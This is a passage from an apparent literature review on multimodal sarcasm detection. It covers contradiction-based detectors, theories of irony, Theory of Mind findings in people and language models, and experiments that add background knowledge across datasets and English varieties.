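One objection is that sarcasm does not need a contradiction. Another post from Guo and colleagues shows an Easter cup with the caption "no jesus on this easter cup ?!?! time to throw a fit!" The cup has no Jesus on it, so the caption is accurate, and the writer is apparently mocking people who get angry about such things. Giora's farmer, who praises lovely picnic weather during a drought, also says something true. PC-MNet failed on a clip of this sort, in which a character mocks a messy room in pseudo-scientific language and a sincere tone. With no change of voice or face to contradict the words, the model labelled the line sincere.

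Defenders can answer that something is still out of place in all of these examples. The farmer praises weather that is ruining the crops, and nobody should throw a fit over a cup. Joshi and colleagues treat incongruity in this broad sense as a necessary condition for sarcasm. The broad version is hard to refute, but it is much weaker than the original claim. If the clash can be with anything the speaker wants or the audience expects, a detector has to know those wants and expectations before it can find the clash, and it can't learn them by comparing the caption with the photo.

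The opposite objection is that a contradiction is not enough to make a remark sarcastic. Joshi and colleagues give "The movie starts slow but the climax is great" as an example of a sincere remark that combines a negative word with a positive one. The caption about cats clashes with the flood only because it belongs to another photo, and Mukhametsharip and colleagues built their test around such captions.

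Large models' errors also fit this view badly, because on single-image posts most of them are false alarms, where the model labels a non-sarcastic post as sarcastic. However, GPT-5.4 misses many sarcastic posts in MMSD3.0, so overlooked contradictions may explain some failures there.

### Detectors that learn which clashes count

Supporters reply that a detector doesn't have to rely on d alone. In the table above, the sarcastic caption and the cats have the same d but different vectors, so a classifier that receives the vectors can learn to tell them apart. Recent detectors do this in several ways.

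*Focus on What You Need* addresses the problem of irrelevant objects in the image. A photo of a flood may also contain trees, a fence and a parked car that have nothing to do with the caption, so a detector that searches for differences between image and caption will find many. The paper's system computes a gate G between 0 and 1 for the caption's features and sets each feature to G × (the version informed by the image) + (1 − G) × (the original). When G is near zero, the image has almost no influence on the caption's features.

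GDCNet first uses a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, to describe the photo without access to the caption. It then measures how far the caption differs from the description in meaning and in sentiment, and how well the description fits the photo. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the description "a picnic table stands in water" probabilities of 0.1 positive, 0.8 neutral and 0.1 negative, and gives "Perfect weather for a picnic" 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The sentiment gap is the sum of the differences, 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.6. The caption about the cats, at 0.2, 0.8 and 0, has a gap of only 0.2. These numbers are also invented, but they show how measuring sentiment can separate captions that measuring meaning cannot. The sentiment gap would not help with "Happy birthday, Grandma!", which is cheerful but unrelated to the flood.

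Guo and colleagues change the training rule instead. Their penalty is max(0, m − s) for a sincere post and max(0, s + m) for a sarcastic one, where s is the cosine similarity between text and image and m is a fixed margin. This pulls text and image together in sincere posts and pushes them apart in sarcastic ones, whereas GDCNet's matching penalty pulls them together in both.

All these teams tested their systems with parts removed, and the table shows what each system lost without the part that most directly measures or enforces contradiction. It includes GCCN, a simpler detector from the HCIG paper, because GCCN's contradiction score can be switched off separately.

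| Detector | Collection | Measure | Complete | Without that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCCN, Verma and colleagues | MMSD | accuracy | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Guo and colleagues' detector | MMSD2.0 | accuracy | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| GDCNet, Zhang and colleagues | MMSD2.0 | accuracy | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| PC-MNet, Li and colleagues | MUStARD | macro-F1 | 81.6 | 76.3 |

Measuring contradiction improves scores by about one to five points. But GDCNet without its discrepancy module still scores 13 points above the 71.1% that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Most of the lead over prompted models must therefore come from something else, probably from training on the dataset's labels.

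The training posts also limit what these systems can learn about accidental clashes. The sincere posts in MMSD are mostly ordinary tweets whose writers chose the picture, so a detector rarely sees a caption unrelated to its image. Guo and colleagues' rule penalizes a sincere post if its similarity is below m and a sarcastic one if it is above −m. An unrelated caption would often score near zero, between the two thresholds, where the rule favors neither label.

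Better training data could fix that, but it could not help when a scheduling program posts last week's sunny caption with a photo of today's flood. That post is identical to the sarcastic one, so any detector that receives only the caption and the photo must give both the same answer. A person given only the caption and the photo would have the same trouble.

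## The view that the hard part is inferring what the speaker means

The scheduled caption and the sarcastic one differ only in what the author meant. Some researchers think inferring that meaning is the main difficulty. In their view, the clash between words and picture is just a clue, and a reader understands the sarcasm by working out why the author created the clash. If they are right, a model that detects clashes without inferring the intent behind them should flag too many posts as sarcastic, as GPT-5.4 does on single images. It should also improve when a prompt makes it state the author's intent.

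If somebody says "Perfect weather for a picnic" while the picnic ground is under water, the remark could be a mistake, a lie or sarcasm, depending on whether the speaker believes it and whether they want the listener to believe it.

| | What the speaker believes | What the speaker wants listeners to think the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The weather is good | The weather is good |
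| Lie | The weather is bad | The weather is good |
| Sarcasm | The weather is bad | The weather is bad |

The words and the flood are the same in every row. To rule out a mistake, the listener has to judge what the speaker believes about the world, which psychologists call first-order Theory of Mind. To rule out a lie, the listener has to judge what the speaker wants others to think the speaker believes. This is a second-order judgement because it concerns a thought about a thought.

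### Three theories of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in conversation normally expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Grice called these expectations maxims, and noticed that a speaker can break one so openly that the listener looks for another meaning instead of suspecting a lie. In his example, X has betrayed a close friend's secret to a business rival, and the friend says, "X is a fine friend." Everyone present knows that he doesn't believe this, so he must mean something related, most obviously the opposite.

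The same argument works for the picnic post. Readers can see the water, so the author can't be trying to fool them. Unless the author is talking nonsense, the caption must mean something else, most likely that the weather is awful. Most of this argument is about what the author knows and expects readers to realise, and only a small part is about the clash.

Grice later found a gap in his account of irony. In *Further Notes on Logic and Conversation* (1978), he imagined someone who sees a car with a smashed window and says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." The remark is obviously false, but it is baffling, not ironic. Grice concluded that irony must also express a feeling or judgement, usually a hostile one. A detector that responded only to contradiction would wrongly flag this remark as ironic.

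Sperber and Wilson thought Grice had not explained why anyone would say the opposite of what they mean. In *Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction* (1981) they proposed that an ironic speaker echoes, rather than asserts, a thought that somebody has had, or might have had, in order to mock it. The picnic caption might echo a cheerful forecast, a friend's assurance or the author's own hopes that morning. The reader has to recognise that the caption repeats such a thought, guess roughly whose it was, and see that the author now finds it ridiculous.

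On this account the intended meaning need not be the opposite of the literal one, so it covers literally true remarks such as the drought-stricken farmer's. It also explains why people say "Lovely weather" in a storm much more often than "Awful weather" in sunshine. Hopes and social norms are mostly positive, so there is nearly always a positive thought to echo.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig objected that it can be hard to find anyone being echoed. *On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (1984) uses the example of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, something nobody had seriously suggested. Clark and Gerrig argued that an ironic speaker pretends to be a person who would say such a thing, talking to an audience that would accept it. Whoever wrote the picnic post might be playing a relentlessly cheerful picnicker. Readers have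 to recognise the act, realise that the writer wants them to, and work out whether the writer is mocking the character, the gullible audience or both. Sperber and Wilson can reply that an echoed thought need not belong to any particular person, though this makes the idea of an echo much looser.

The caption is a false statement for Grice, a kind of quotation for Sperber and Wilson, and a line in a performance for Clark and Gerrig. All agree that it is not the author's own opinion and that the author wants readers to notice this. These accounts don't show that readers actually reason through any of these arguments. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* makes this point about Grice, who showed how a listener could rationally recover a message but left open how listeners actually do it.

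### How much people rely on Theory of Mind

The classic evidence comes from Francesca Happé's 1993 study, which compared small groups of autistic readers who had passed different false-belief tests. In a first-order test, participants say where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away. In a second-order test, they say what one character thinks another believes. Readers who passed only the first-order test generally understood metaphors but not irony, while those who passed both understood irony too.

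The result was influential enough that, according to *Metaphor Comprehension in Schizophrenic Patients*, two later studies treated poor comprehension of irony and metaphor as indirect evidence of weak Theory of Mind in schizophrenia. That approach assumes the two are linked, so it cannot test whether they are. In *Mental State Inferences Abilities Contribution to Verbal Irony Comprehension in Older Adults*, Gaudreau, Monetta and colleagues (2015) measured Theory of Mind and irony comprehension separately in 30 people with mild cognitive impairment and 30 healthy people. The impaired group did worse on second-order Theory of Mind and on telling ironic remarks from sincere ones. But cognitive impairment can also affect memory and attention, so both problems may have another cause.

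Later work on autism complicates Happé's picture. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* discusses two studies in which autistic participants could tell ironic remarks from literal ones. However, they had only two answers to choose from, and the ironic remarks clashed with the context and were spoken in a marked tone of voice. Participants could succeed by rejecting the literal meaning, without working out what the speaker meant. According to *No one-to-one mapping*, autistic people perform at chance when tone of voice does not reveal the answer and the speaker's perspective matters. Most sarcasm tests for models resemble the easier version, because they ask for a yes or no answer.

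A 2018 meta-analysis by Tamar Kalandadze and colleagues does not fit easily with Happé's result. Autistic people understood figurative language less well than other people overall, but the difference was small and not statistically significant when the groups had similar language ability. The difference was also larger for metaphor than for irony and sarcasm, the opposite of what Happé's ordering predicts. General language skill may therefore explain part of what psychologists had attributed to Theory of Mind.

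Children usually begin to understand simple irony at about five or six and keep improving for years. They start to tell jokes from lies at about the age when their own lies become effective, which fits the second-order account. But a child who has Theory of Mind does not always use it. *No one-to-one mapping* describes an experiment in which a speaker who could see three of four picture cards asked for "the card with pears". The listener could also see the fourth card, which showed only pears, but the speaker could not have meant that one. Children aged five to seven, all of whom had passed a false-belief test, mostly chose it anyway. Adults chose it in 20% to 25% of their responses.

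Adults take similar shortcuts with irony. In one story from the same article, David assures his friend Anaïs that she will do well in her exam. She can't understand most of the questions, and then leaves him a message saying that it went smoothly. Participants know the message is ironic, but David doesn't know how the exam went. When asked whether David would take the message as ironic, participants under time pressure tended to say yes. They had noticed that the message clashed with the facts but had not considered what David knew.

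In another experiment, participants had to use a remark such as "Yes, you know how much I like physics!" to work out which of two books the speaker wanted. Knowing the speaker's tastes made them more accurate but slower. A marked facial expression made them faster and sometimes less accurate. Whether people consider the speaker's mind seems to depend on how much time they have and which other clues are available.

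Brain imaging supports a connection between understanding irony and Theory of Mind. *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements* reports a meta-analysis of the 12 functional magnetic resonance imaging studies of irony published since 2004. These studies tracked blood flow in the brain, and irony engaged the left-hemisphere language network and areas involved in Theory of Mind. One study described in *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues* also found stronger coupling between a Theory of Mind area and a language area. But activity in an area does not show that understanding irony depends on it. Most of the tasks asked participants to judge a written remark, which may encourage them to think about the speaker.

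### When people think a machine is talking

In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written dialogues. In one, somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and receives the reply "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed a person had written the replies, and 29 believed an AI companion had. The researchers had scripted everything and kept the contradiction between remark and reply the same for both groups, changing only who had supposedly written the reply.

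Afterwards the participants classified the replies that did not fit. Each person had read 40 ironic dialogues, so the human-attributed group gave about 1,200 judgements and the AI-attributed group about 1,160. The human-attributed group called 842 replies (about 70%) ironic and put 177 (about 15%) down to a misunderstanding. The AI-attributed group called 634 (about 55%) ironic and put 455 (about 39%) down to a misunderstanding.

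This is good evidence that people don't detect sarcasm from the contradiction alone. They found the same mismatch more or less ironic depending on whether they thought the writer could have meant it. The mismatch still mattered a lot, since people judged more than half of the replies attributed to an AI to be ironic.

Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. They measured the P600, a positive voltage that appears roughly half a second after a word and that researchers associate with rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one. The P600 was larger for ironic words than for literal ones, by 0.62 microvolts for the supposed human and 0.35 for the supposed AI. An earlier difference, at about a fifth of a second, was also larger for the supposed human, at 0.50 microvolts compared with 0.21 for the supposed AI.

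Rao and colleagues read the smaller P600 effect as a sign that people attribute less intention to an AI. But within the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy also had a smaller P600 effect, which the researchers attribute to easier comprehension. A smaller effect can't straightforwardly mean both less attributed intention and less effort, so the participants' classifications are better evidence than the P600 effect of how much intention people attribute to an AI.

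### Language models on Theory of Mind tests

One objection to the view that sarcasm is hard because it depends on Theory of Mind is that language models already seem to have it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models the same written tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, understood irony better than a group of 50 people did. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did worse than the group. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, while LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both.

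Newer models have also done well on sarcasm in text, as the ContentBench results show. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4 matched adults on tests involving more deeply nested beliefs.

One criticism of Strachan and colleagues' results, reported by Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*, is that the models had memorised the tests, since GPT-4's training data probably included many published Theory of Mind tasks. This criticism is weaker for irony, the only test in the set that was not publicly available. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the published tests, and the models did about as well on those in most cases. On a collection of tests that other researchers built from scratch, though, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

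Another reply is that a model might pass an irony test without using Theory of Mind. The psychologists who included irony in the set assumed that people need Theory of Mind to understand it, which is the claim in dispute. If hurried adults can recognise irony from a contradiction or a tone of voice, a model may be able to recognise it from a contradiction and familiar wording.

The same study shows that a model's caution can look like ignorance on a test. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew that Jill had just bought them. GPT-4 usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 was right every time. It could infer what Lisa knew but would not commit to an answer when asked the original question. Yes-or-no sarcasm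 questions may cause the same problem, since the score would not show whether the model failed to infer the author's intent or merely needed strong evidence to say yes.

More serious doubts come from small changes to familiar stories. In a standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the character. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which many such errors disappeared once the story spelled out that the character could see the contents. That suggests the model had more trouble with what transparency implies than with beliefs. People also have trouble with altered stories of this kind. The 757 participants tested by Strachan and colleagues failed on half of the variations.

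In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues produced the lowest scores with a program that writes stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. The program had selected these stories for being hard, so the 9% does not estimate how often GPT-4o understands beliefs in ordinary text.

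How much this matters for sarcasm depends on the example. The picnic post requires little tracking of who knows what, because the author has seen the flood and knows that readers can see it too. A sitcom line can depend on who was in the room when somebody told a secret. Failures on long chains of events are therefore more worrying for television clips than for most captioned photos.

### Attention heads that respond to beliefs, photographs and code

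Sahin and colleagues looked inside a model to see how it passes false-belief tests. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open, text-only language model, and repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it.

They also wrote stories about photographs. If a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, the picture still shows it on Elm Avenue. A third set used Python, in which a program can either copy a list or give it a second name. A copy keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name always refers to the current ones. In each case, something represents the world, and when the world changes, the representation may or may not change too.

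The researchers examined Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They ran the model on one prompt, saved the output of a single head, and inserted it during a run on a slightly different prompt. Some pairs of prompts had the same correct answer for different reasons. For example, Alice might expect the truck on Elm Avenue because she missed its departure, or because she saw it arrive. Inserting the output of a head that stored "Elm Avenue" would change nothing, but inserting the output of one that encoded "her belief is out of date" should push the model towards the other street.

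To measure the effect, let a and b be the model's scores for its original answer and the alternative, before the model turns scores into probabilities. Let a* and b* be the same scores after the swap. The effect of the head is

(b* − a*) − (b − a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original answer scores 12 and the alternative 9 before the swap, and 11 and 14 after it. The original answer's lead falls from 3 to −3, so the effect is 3 − (−3) = 6, a strong push towards the alternative.

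Two largely separate groups of heads mattered. Heads in the middle layers responded to whether a representation had diverged from the world, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across the model's heads for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code, where 1 would mean that the patterns rose and fell exactly together. Sahin and colleagues then altered the 22 main divergence heads using signals from each task. On belief questions, the photograph signal moved scores 23.2 points towards the alternative answer, compared with 20.9 for the belief signal and 15.6 for the code signal. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, the code signal had 23% of the effect of the photograph signal.

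So Qwen passes these tests at least partly with mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about minds. The model may still have Theory of Mind, because a general mechanism may work well, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether belief-specific mechanisms exist elsewhere in the model. People do seem to have a more specialised mechanism, since one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

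Sahin and colleagues did not test sarcasm, but their result suggests how a model could partly understand it. A caption is also a representation of the world, and "Perfect weather for a picnic" does not match the flood. If the same heads responded to that mismatch, the model could find the contradiction without any component dedicated to sarcasm. Finding contradictions and passing false-belief tests might then depend on the same ability, which would make the two explanations of models' difficulties less separate than they look.

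The mismatch signal would still not identify sarcasm, because a mistake or a lie produces the same mismatch between words and world. In the false-belief story, the model has to report Alice's wrong belief, whereas the sarcastic author is right about the weather and only the caption is wrong. To identify sarcasm, the model would also have to represent whether the speaker knows about the mismatch and wants listeners to notice it. Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not cover attributing intentions or second-order beliefs.

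Researchers could test the connection by taking the divergence signal from false-belief stories and adding it while a model judges captions. If the model then called more sincere captions sarcastic, the mechanism would play a part in how the model detects sarcasm. If it also called more honest mistakes sarcastic, the signal would carry only the mismatch. The experiment would need either a model that accepts images or written descriptions of the photos.

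### Tests that use images and video

Text-only tests don't require inferring someone's intention from a picture. Three collections do, although none consists only of sarcasm.

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) introduces CulturalToM-VQA, a set of 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 images of social scenes. One of its six categories covers irony, sarcasm, hints and other non-literal communication. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered 93.9% of the full set correctly, and people answered 98.3% of a sample of 481 questions correctly.

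The researchers then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions without the images. Its accuracy hardly changed, as the table shows for the three image collections.

| Image source | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| CVQA | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| FindingEmo | 92.9% | 90.5% |

The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the model can read intentions from a scene. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, which often describe the situation, so another language model may find the right answer the most plausible one. A simple program that chose the most positively worded answer scored 45% to 56%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong, it also tended to choose positive answers. In a sarcasm test, this tendency would favour reading compliments as sincere.

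Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser (2025), in *VIBE*, separated seeing a cue from interpreting it. They asked annotators to check descriptions of short television clips written by a vision-language model, InternVL2-26B. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while his partner pats his leg. The model correctly reported the smile but interpreted it as joy. Of more than 1,200 cues the model described, the annotators found that 27.3% were not in the video and that the model had misinterpreted 27.5% of the rest.

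The resulting test has 994 questions, each of which names a cue that is really there and offers two interpretations. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 75.3%, while two people who answered 100 questions each averaged 92.5%. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% to 95% on questions where the original model's interpretation had been right, but only 17% to 31% where that interpretation had been wrong, far below the 50% expected from guessing. People scored 82% to 89% on those questions.

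The models tended to make the same mistakes as the model that had described the clips, taking a smile for happiness when the rest of the scene showed otherwise. A reader makes a similar mistake by taking sarcastic praise at face value. Chakraborty and colleagues selected clips whose emotions models had already misjudged, so the test exaggerates how often such mistakes occur. Still, the people's scores show that the clips contained enough information to avoid them.

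*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to sarcasm. GPT-4o wrote indirect remarks in the style of sarcasm, humour or idiom for 1,677 images, and human raters picked the best ones. Each remark is a disguised request to somebody in the picture. In one item, the speaker wants a person to move a car parked in front of a fire hydrant. The model being tested chooses among the speaker's real intention, a literal reading of the remark, an interpretation that belongs to a different scene, and one that mentions an object missing from the image.

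On a sample of 400 questions, people were right 94.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 72.3%, GPT-4o 62.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60.3%. Most models' most common mistake was choosing the literal reading. LLaVA-OneVision 7B chose it in 183 of its 236 errors. GPT-4o chose it in 63 of its 151 errors, about as often as it chose the interpretation from a different scene. People chose the literal reading only four times.

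The smaller models' mistakes are what one would expect if they did not infer the speaker's purpose from the words. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-4o, which misread the scene nearly as often as the remark. On the images from films, GPT-4o also did better with its own short written description of the image (69.5%) than with the image itself (65.1%). Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse with the description (55.6%) than with the image (74.2%).

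VAGUE also requires models to identify a speaker's practical goal, such as getting a car moved, whereas understanding a sarcastic post usually means recognising an attitude. A model could work out that the speaker wants the car moved without noticing that they are mocking the driver. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the results do not cover GPT-5.4 or later models.

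## The view that the hard part is world knowledge and culture

Inferring what a speaker means requires some idea of what people in the speaker's position usually want, and some researchers think models lack this knowledge. Even in the picnic post, a reader who did not know that people picnic on dry ground would see no clash. Understanding other posts requires knowing who is in the picture, what was in last week's news or how a particular group jokes. On this view, a model might be able to compare text with images and reason about intentions, but still miss the sarcasm because it lacks the relevant background knowledge.

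Ignorance can also make a sincere post look sarcastic. Suppose someone captions a photo of a sunny beach "Perfect Christmas weather". A reader who associates Christmas with snow may suspect a joke, but if the photo comes from Sydney, where Christmas falls in summer, the caption is probably sincere. Because the knowledge view can explain both missed sarcasm and the false alarms that large models produce on single images, it is hard to refute by looking at errors alone. A better test is to give a model the missing facts and see whether the errors disappear.

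### A pardon that never happened

Wan and colleagues give the example of a post in MMSD3.0 about a pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., with pictures of people and a bear. A model could describe the pictures correctly and still mistake the post for news, because American presidents do pardon politicians.

The sarcasm depends on events from 2024. In August, the public learned that Kennedy had left a dead bear cub in New York's Central Park ten years earlier. In December, President Biden pardoned his son. The author invented a pardon of Kennedy for the bear to ridicule the claim that Biden's decision wasn't nepotism.

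The training data of a model with an October 2024 cutoff would cover the bear but not the pardon of Biden's son. The model might reasonably treat Kennedy's pardon as a real event from after the cutoff. To recognise that the pardon was invented, a model needs enough knowledge of the period to be confident that its training data would have mentioned a real one, and it can't get that knowledge by comparing the text with the pictures.

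In *Irony's Edge* (1994), the literary theorist Linda Hutcheon rejected the classical definition of irony and argued that irony relies on knowledge shared within what she called discursive communities. She gives the example of an art show in Germany where she missed the artist's irony. When she returned to the exhibit after living in the country for several years, she got much more out of it.

Hutcheon's anecdote doesn't show exactly what had changed, since several years in Germany teach a person facts, habits and a sense of humour together. But it suggests that the knowledge needed to understand irony is more than a list of facts. If she is right, it also matters who labels the data, because an annotator from outside the community may miss the irony just as the model does.

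### Adding objects and facts to the prompt

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge without training the models. Their system uses Fast-RCNN, an object detector, to list the things in a photo along with attributes such as shape and colour. It then looks up those things and the words of the caption in ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts, such as "hospital" with "sickness" and "red" with "warning". The system adds the objects and related concepts to the model's prompt. For the picnic post, the detector might contribute "table" and "water", and ConceptNet might connect "picnic" with good weather.

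The researchers tested four models on the 2,409 test posts of MMSD, with and without these additions. The published tables list one model as GPT-4o, but it was GPT-4o-mini. Each cell below shows the result before and after the additions. The accuracies are as published, and the other columns are calculated from accuracy and F1, assuming that F1 is for the sarcastic class.

| Model | Accuracy | Sarcastic posts found | Other posts wrongly flagged | d′ |
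|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.1% → 60.3% | nearly 100% → 73% | 98% → 48% | unclear → 0.7 |
| MiniGPT | 44.2% → 50.0% | 84% → 82% | 82% → 71% | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 42.5% → 51.5% | 89% → 84% | 88% → 70% | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% → 75.3% | 94% → 80% | 52% → 28% | 1.5 → 1.4 |

Accuracy rose for every model, by as much as 19 percentage points for LLaVA. But a program that always answers "not sarcastic" would get 60.2%. LLaVA only matched it, and MiniGPT and InstructBLIP stayed well below. Only GPT-4o-mini was clearly better than this baseline, and it was already better before the additions.

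Every model also found less sarcasm after the additions. If the models had been missing sarcasm because they lacked facts, they should have found more. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The facts may have cleared up misunderstandings like the one about Christmas in Sydney, or a longer prompt full of neutral detail may have made the models less inclined to answer "sarcastic".

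The last column helps to separate these explanations. Psychologists use d′ to measure how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, regardless of how readily they say yes. It is

d′ = z(share of sarcastic posts found) − z(share of other posts flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. For GPT-4o-mini it was 1.52 − 0.06, or about 1.5, before the additions and 0.85 + 0.59, or about 1.4, after them. Its gain of nine points is therefore about what one would expect if the model had become more cautious without getting any better at recognising sarcasm. This calculation assumes that the model's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true. MiniGPT and InstructBLIP did get better at telling the posts apart, though they started from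 almost nothing. LLaVA's starting rates are too close to 100% for a reliable estimate.

Even for the models that improved, the study cannot show that knowledge made the difference, because Wang and colleagues always added the objects and the ConceptNet links together. The list of objects alone may have caused the improvement by making up for weak vision. ConceptNet also covers only general knowledge. It might help a model understand picnics and hospitals, but not why somebody wants to pardon Kennedy.

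The same additions improved the models' explanations of sarcastic posts on every word-overlap measure. InstructBLIP's METEOR score rose from 7.9 to 30.4. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the prompt, since a prompt that lists the objects in a photo gives the model words the human explanation is likely to contain.

### Adding only the facts

The SEAF detector provides the clearest separate test of knowledge for posts with images. Wan and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write a sentence of factual background about each person, brand, product, place or cultural reference that a general reader might not know. They told the model not to call anything sarcastic or guess what the author meant. The detector then received this background along with the post. In the Kennedy example, the background explained the bear and Biden's pardon of his son.

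The researchers trained versions of the detector that differed only in the generated text they added to the post. The table gives each version's macro-F1 on MMSD3.0, averaged over three training runs.

| Text added to the post | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Background facts | 86.0 |
| Complete analysis, including background and image descriptions | 83.8 |
| Nothing | 83.7 |
| Analysis without the background facts | 83.5 |
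| Summary of the post, about as long as the background | 83.1 |

Only the background helped when added by itself. A summary of similar length lowered the score slightly, so the benefit did not come from having more text. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.6%, or about 40 more correct answers on the 1,624 test posts. In a related test on the single-image posts of MMSD2.0, removing the background lowered macro-F1 by 1.2 points, about half as much as on MMSD3.0. Background facts therefore matter for some posts, but the detector classifies most posts correctly without them.

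Another result from the same study makes even this gain look fragile. When the researchers trained and tested the detector with background and image descriptions from a different model, Qwen3.8-flash, its macro-F1 was 83.4, slightly below the 83.7 the original detector got without any background. Swapping in Qwen3.8-flash's text only at test time made almost no difference, so the facts were probably not worse. The paper doesn't explain the lower score after training, but the detector may have learned from the style of Qwen3-VL-8B's text as well as its facts.

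### Australian, Indian and British English

Knowledge of a community is harder to add than a sentence about a politician. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected text-only posts from Australia, India and Britain. Their sarcasm data came from comments on Reddit forums such as "melbourne", "IndiaSpeaks" and "GreatBritishMemes". One native speaker of each variety labelled the comments, and a second person labelled 50 of them as a check. Agreement on sarcasm, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 for Australia, 0.51 for India and 0.63 for Britain.

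The researchers trained nine language models on each variety and tested them on the same one. The macro-F1 column gives the average of the nine models. The constant-answer figures and the number of sarcastic training comments are calculated from the published sizes and percentages.

| Variety | Sarcastic comments | Sarcastic comments for training | Average macro-F1 | Always "not sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
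| Australian | 42% | about 740 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| British | 22% | about 220 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Indian | 13% | about 220 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The models did worst on Indian English, and the gap widens when their scores are compared with a baseline that always gives the same answer. Srirag and colleagues contrast varieties such as Australian and British English, which people mostly speak as a first language, with Indian English, which most of its speakers use alongside other languages. But the number of sarcastic training examples could also explain the gap. The Australian models had more than three times as many as the British or Indian models. The British and Indian models had about the same number, and their scores differ by only 0.02.

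The researchers also trained Mistral, one of the two best models, on one variety at a time and tested it on the other two. Training on one country's sarcasm lowered the scores on the other countries' comments. They take this as a sign that sarcasm requires knowledge specific to a variety. The proportions of sarcastic comments may again be partly responsible, since a model trained where 42% of comments are sarcastic will probably flag too many where only 13% are.

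A sample of Mistral's mistakes shows what local knowledge might involve. The researchers examined 213 comments and reviews that the model had misclassified, some for sarcasm and others for sentiment. They counted 76 local colloquial expressions, such as "Hospo workers" (hospitality workers) in Australia. The Indian sample contained 97 dialect features, including dropped articles, and eight instances of English mixed with another language. However, the researchers did not count these features in comments that Mistral classified correctly. If dialect and slang are just as common there, they do not explain the mistakes.

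*Nek Minit* (May 2025) used the Australian and Indian comments to test a prompting method on two open-weight language models. The method, pragmatic metacognitive prompting, asks a model to analyse what the speaker implies and takes for granted, then to review that analysis before deciding. It did significantly better than four other prompts at both detecting and explaining sarcasm. It also did better on FLUTE, a dataset in standard American English, so its benefit cannot have come only from bringing out knowledge about Australia or India.

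### Indonesian slang and other languages

Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono (2025), in *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection*, added definitions of difficult words to the same prompting method. They used the transcripts of MUStARD without sound or video, English tweets from the 2018 SemEval competition, and Indonesian tweets, which mix Indonesian with Javanese and other local languages.

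For the Indonesian tweets, they first asked the model to list the words it did not understand. A program searched Google for each word, and the model condensed the results into a short definition. For the English data, they also tried a version without web search, in which a separate tool picked out the names in the text and the model defined them from memory. The table gives the macro-F1 for each version they tested.

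| Data | Model | No definitions | Definitions from the web | Model's own definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian tweets | Qwen-3-8B | 0.517 | 0.611 | |
| Indonesian tweets | Llama-3-8B | 0.479 | 0.481 | |
| SemEval | Qwen-3-8B | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| SemEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| MUStARD | Qwen-3-8B | 0.642 | | 0.656 |
| MUStARD | Llama-3-8B | 0.635 | | 0.590 |
| MUStARD | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.603 | | 0.644 |

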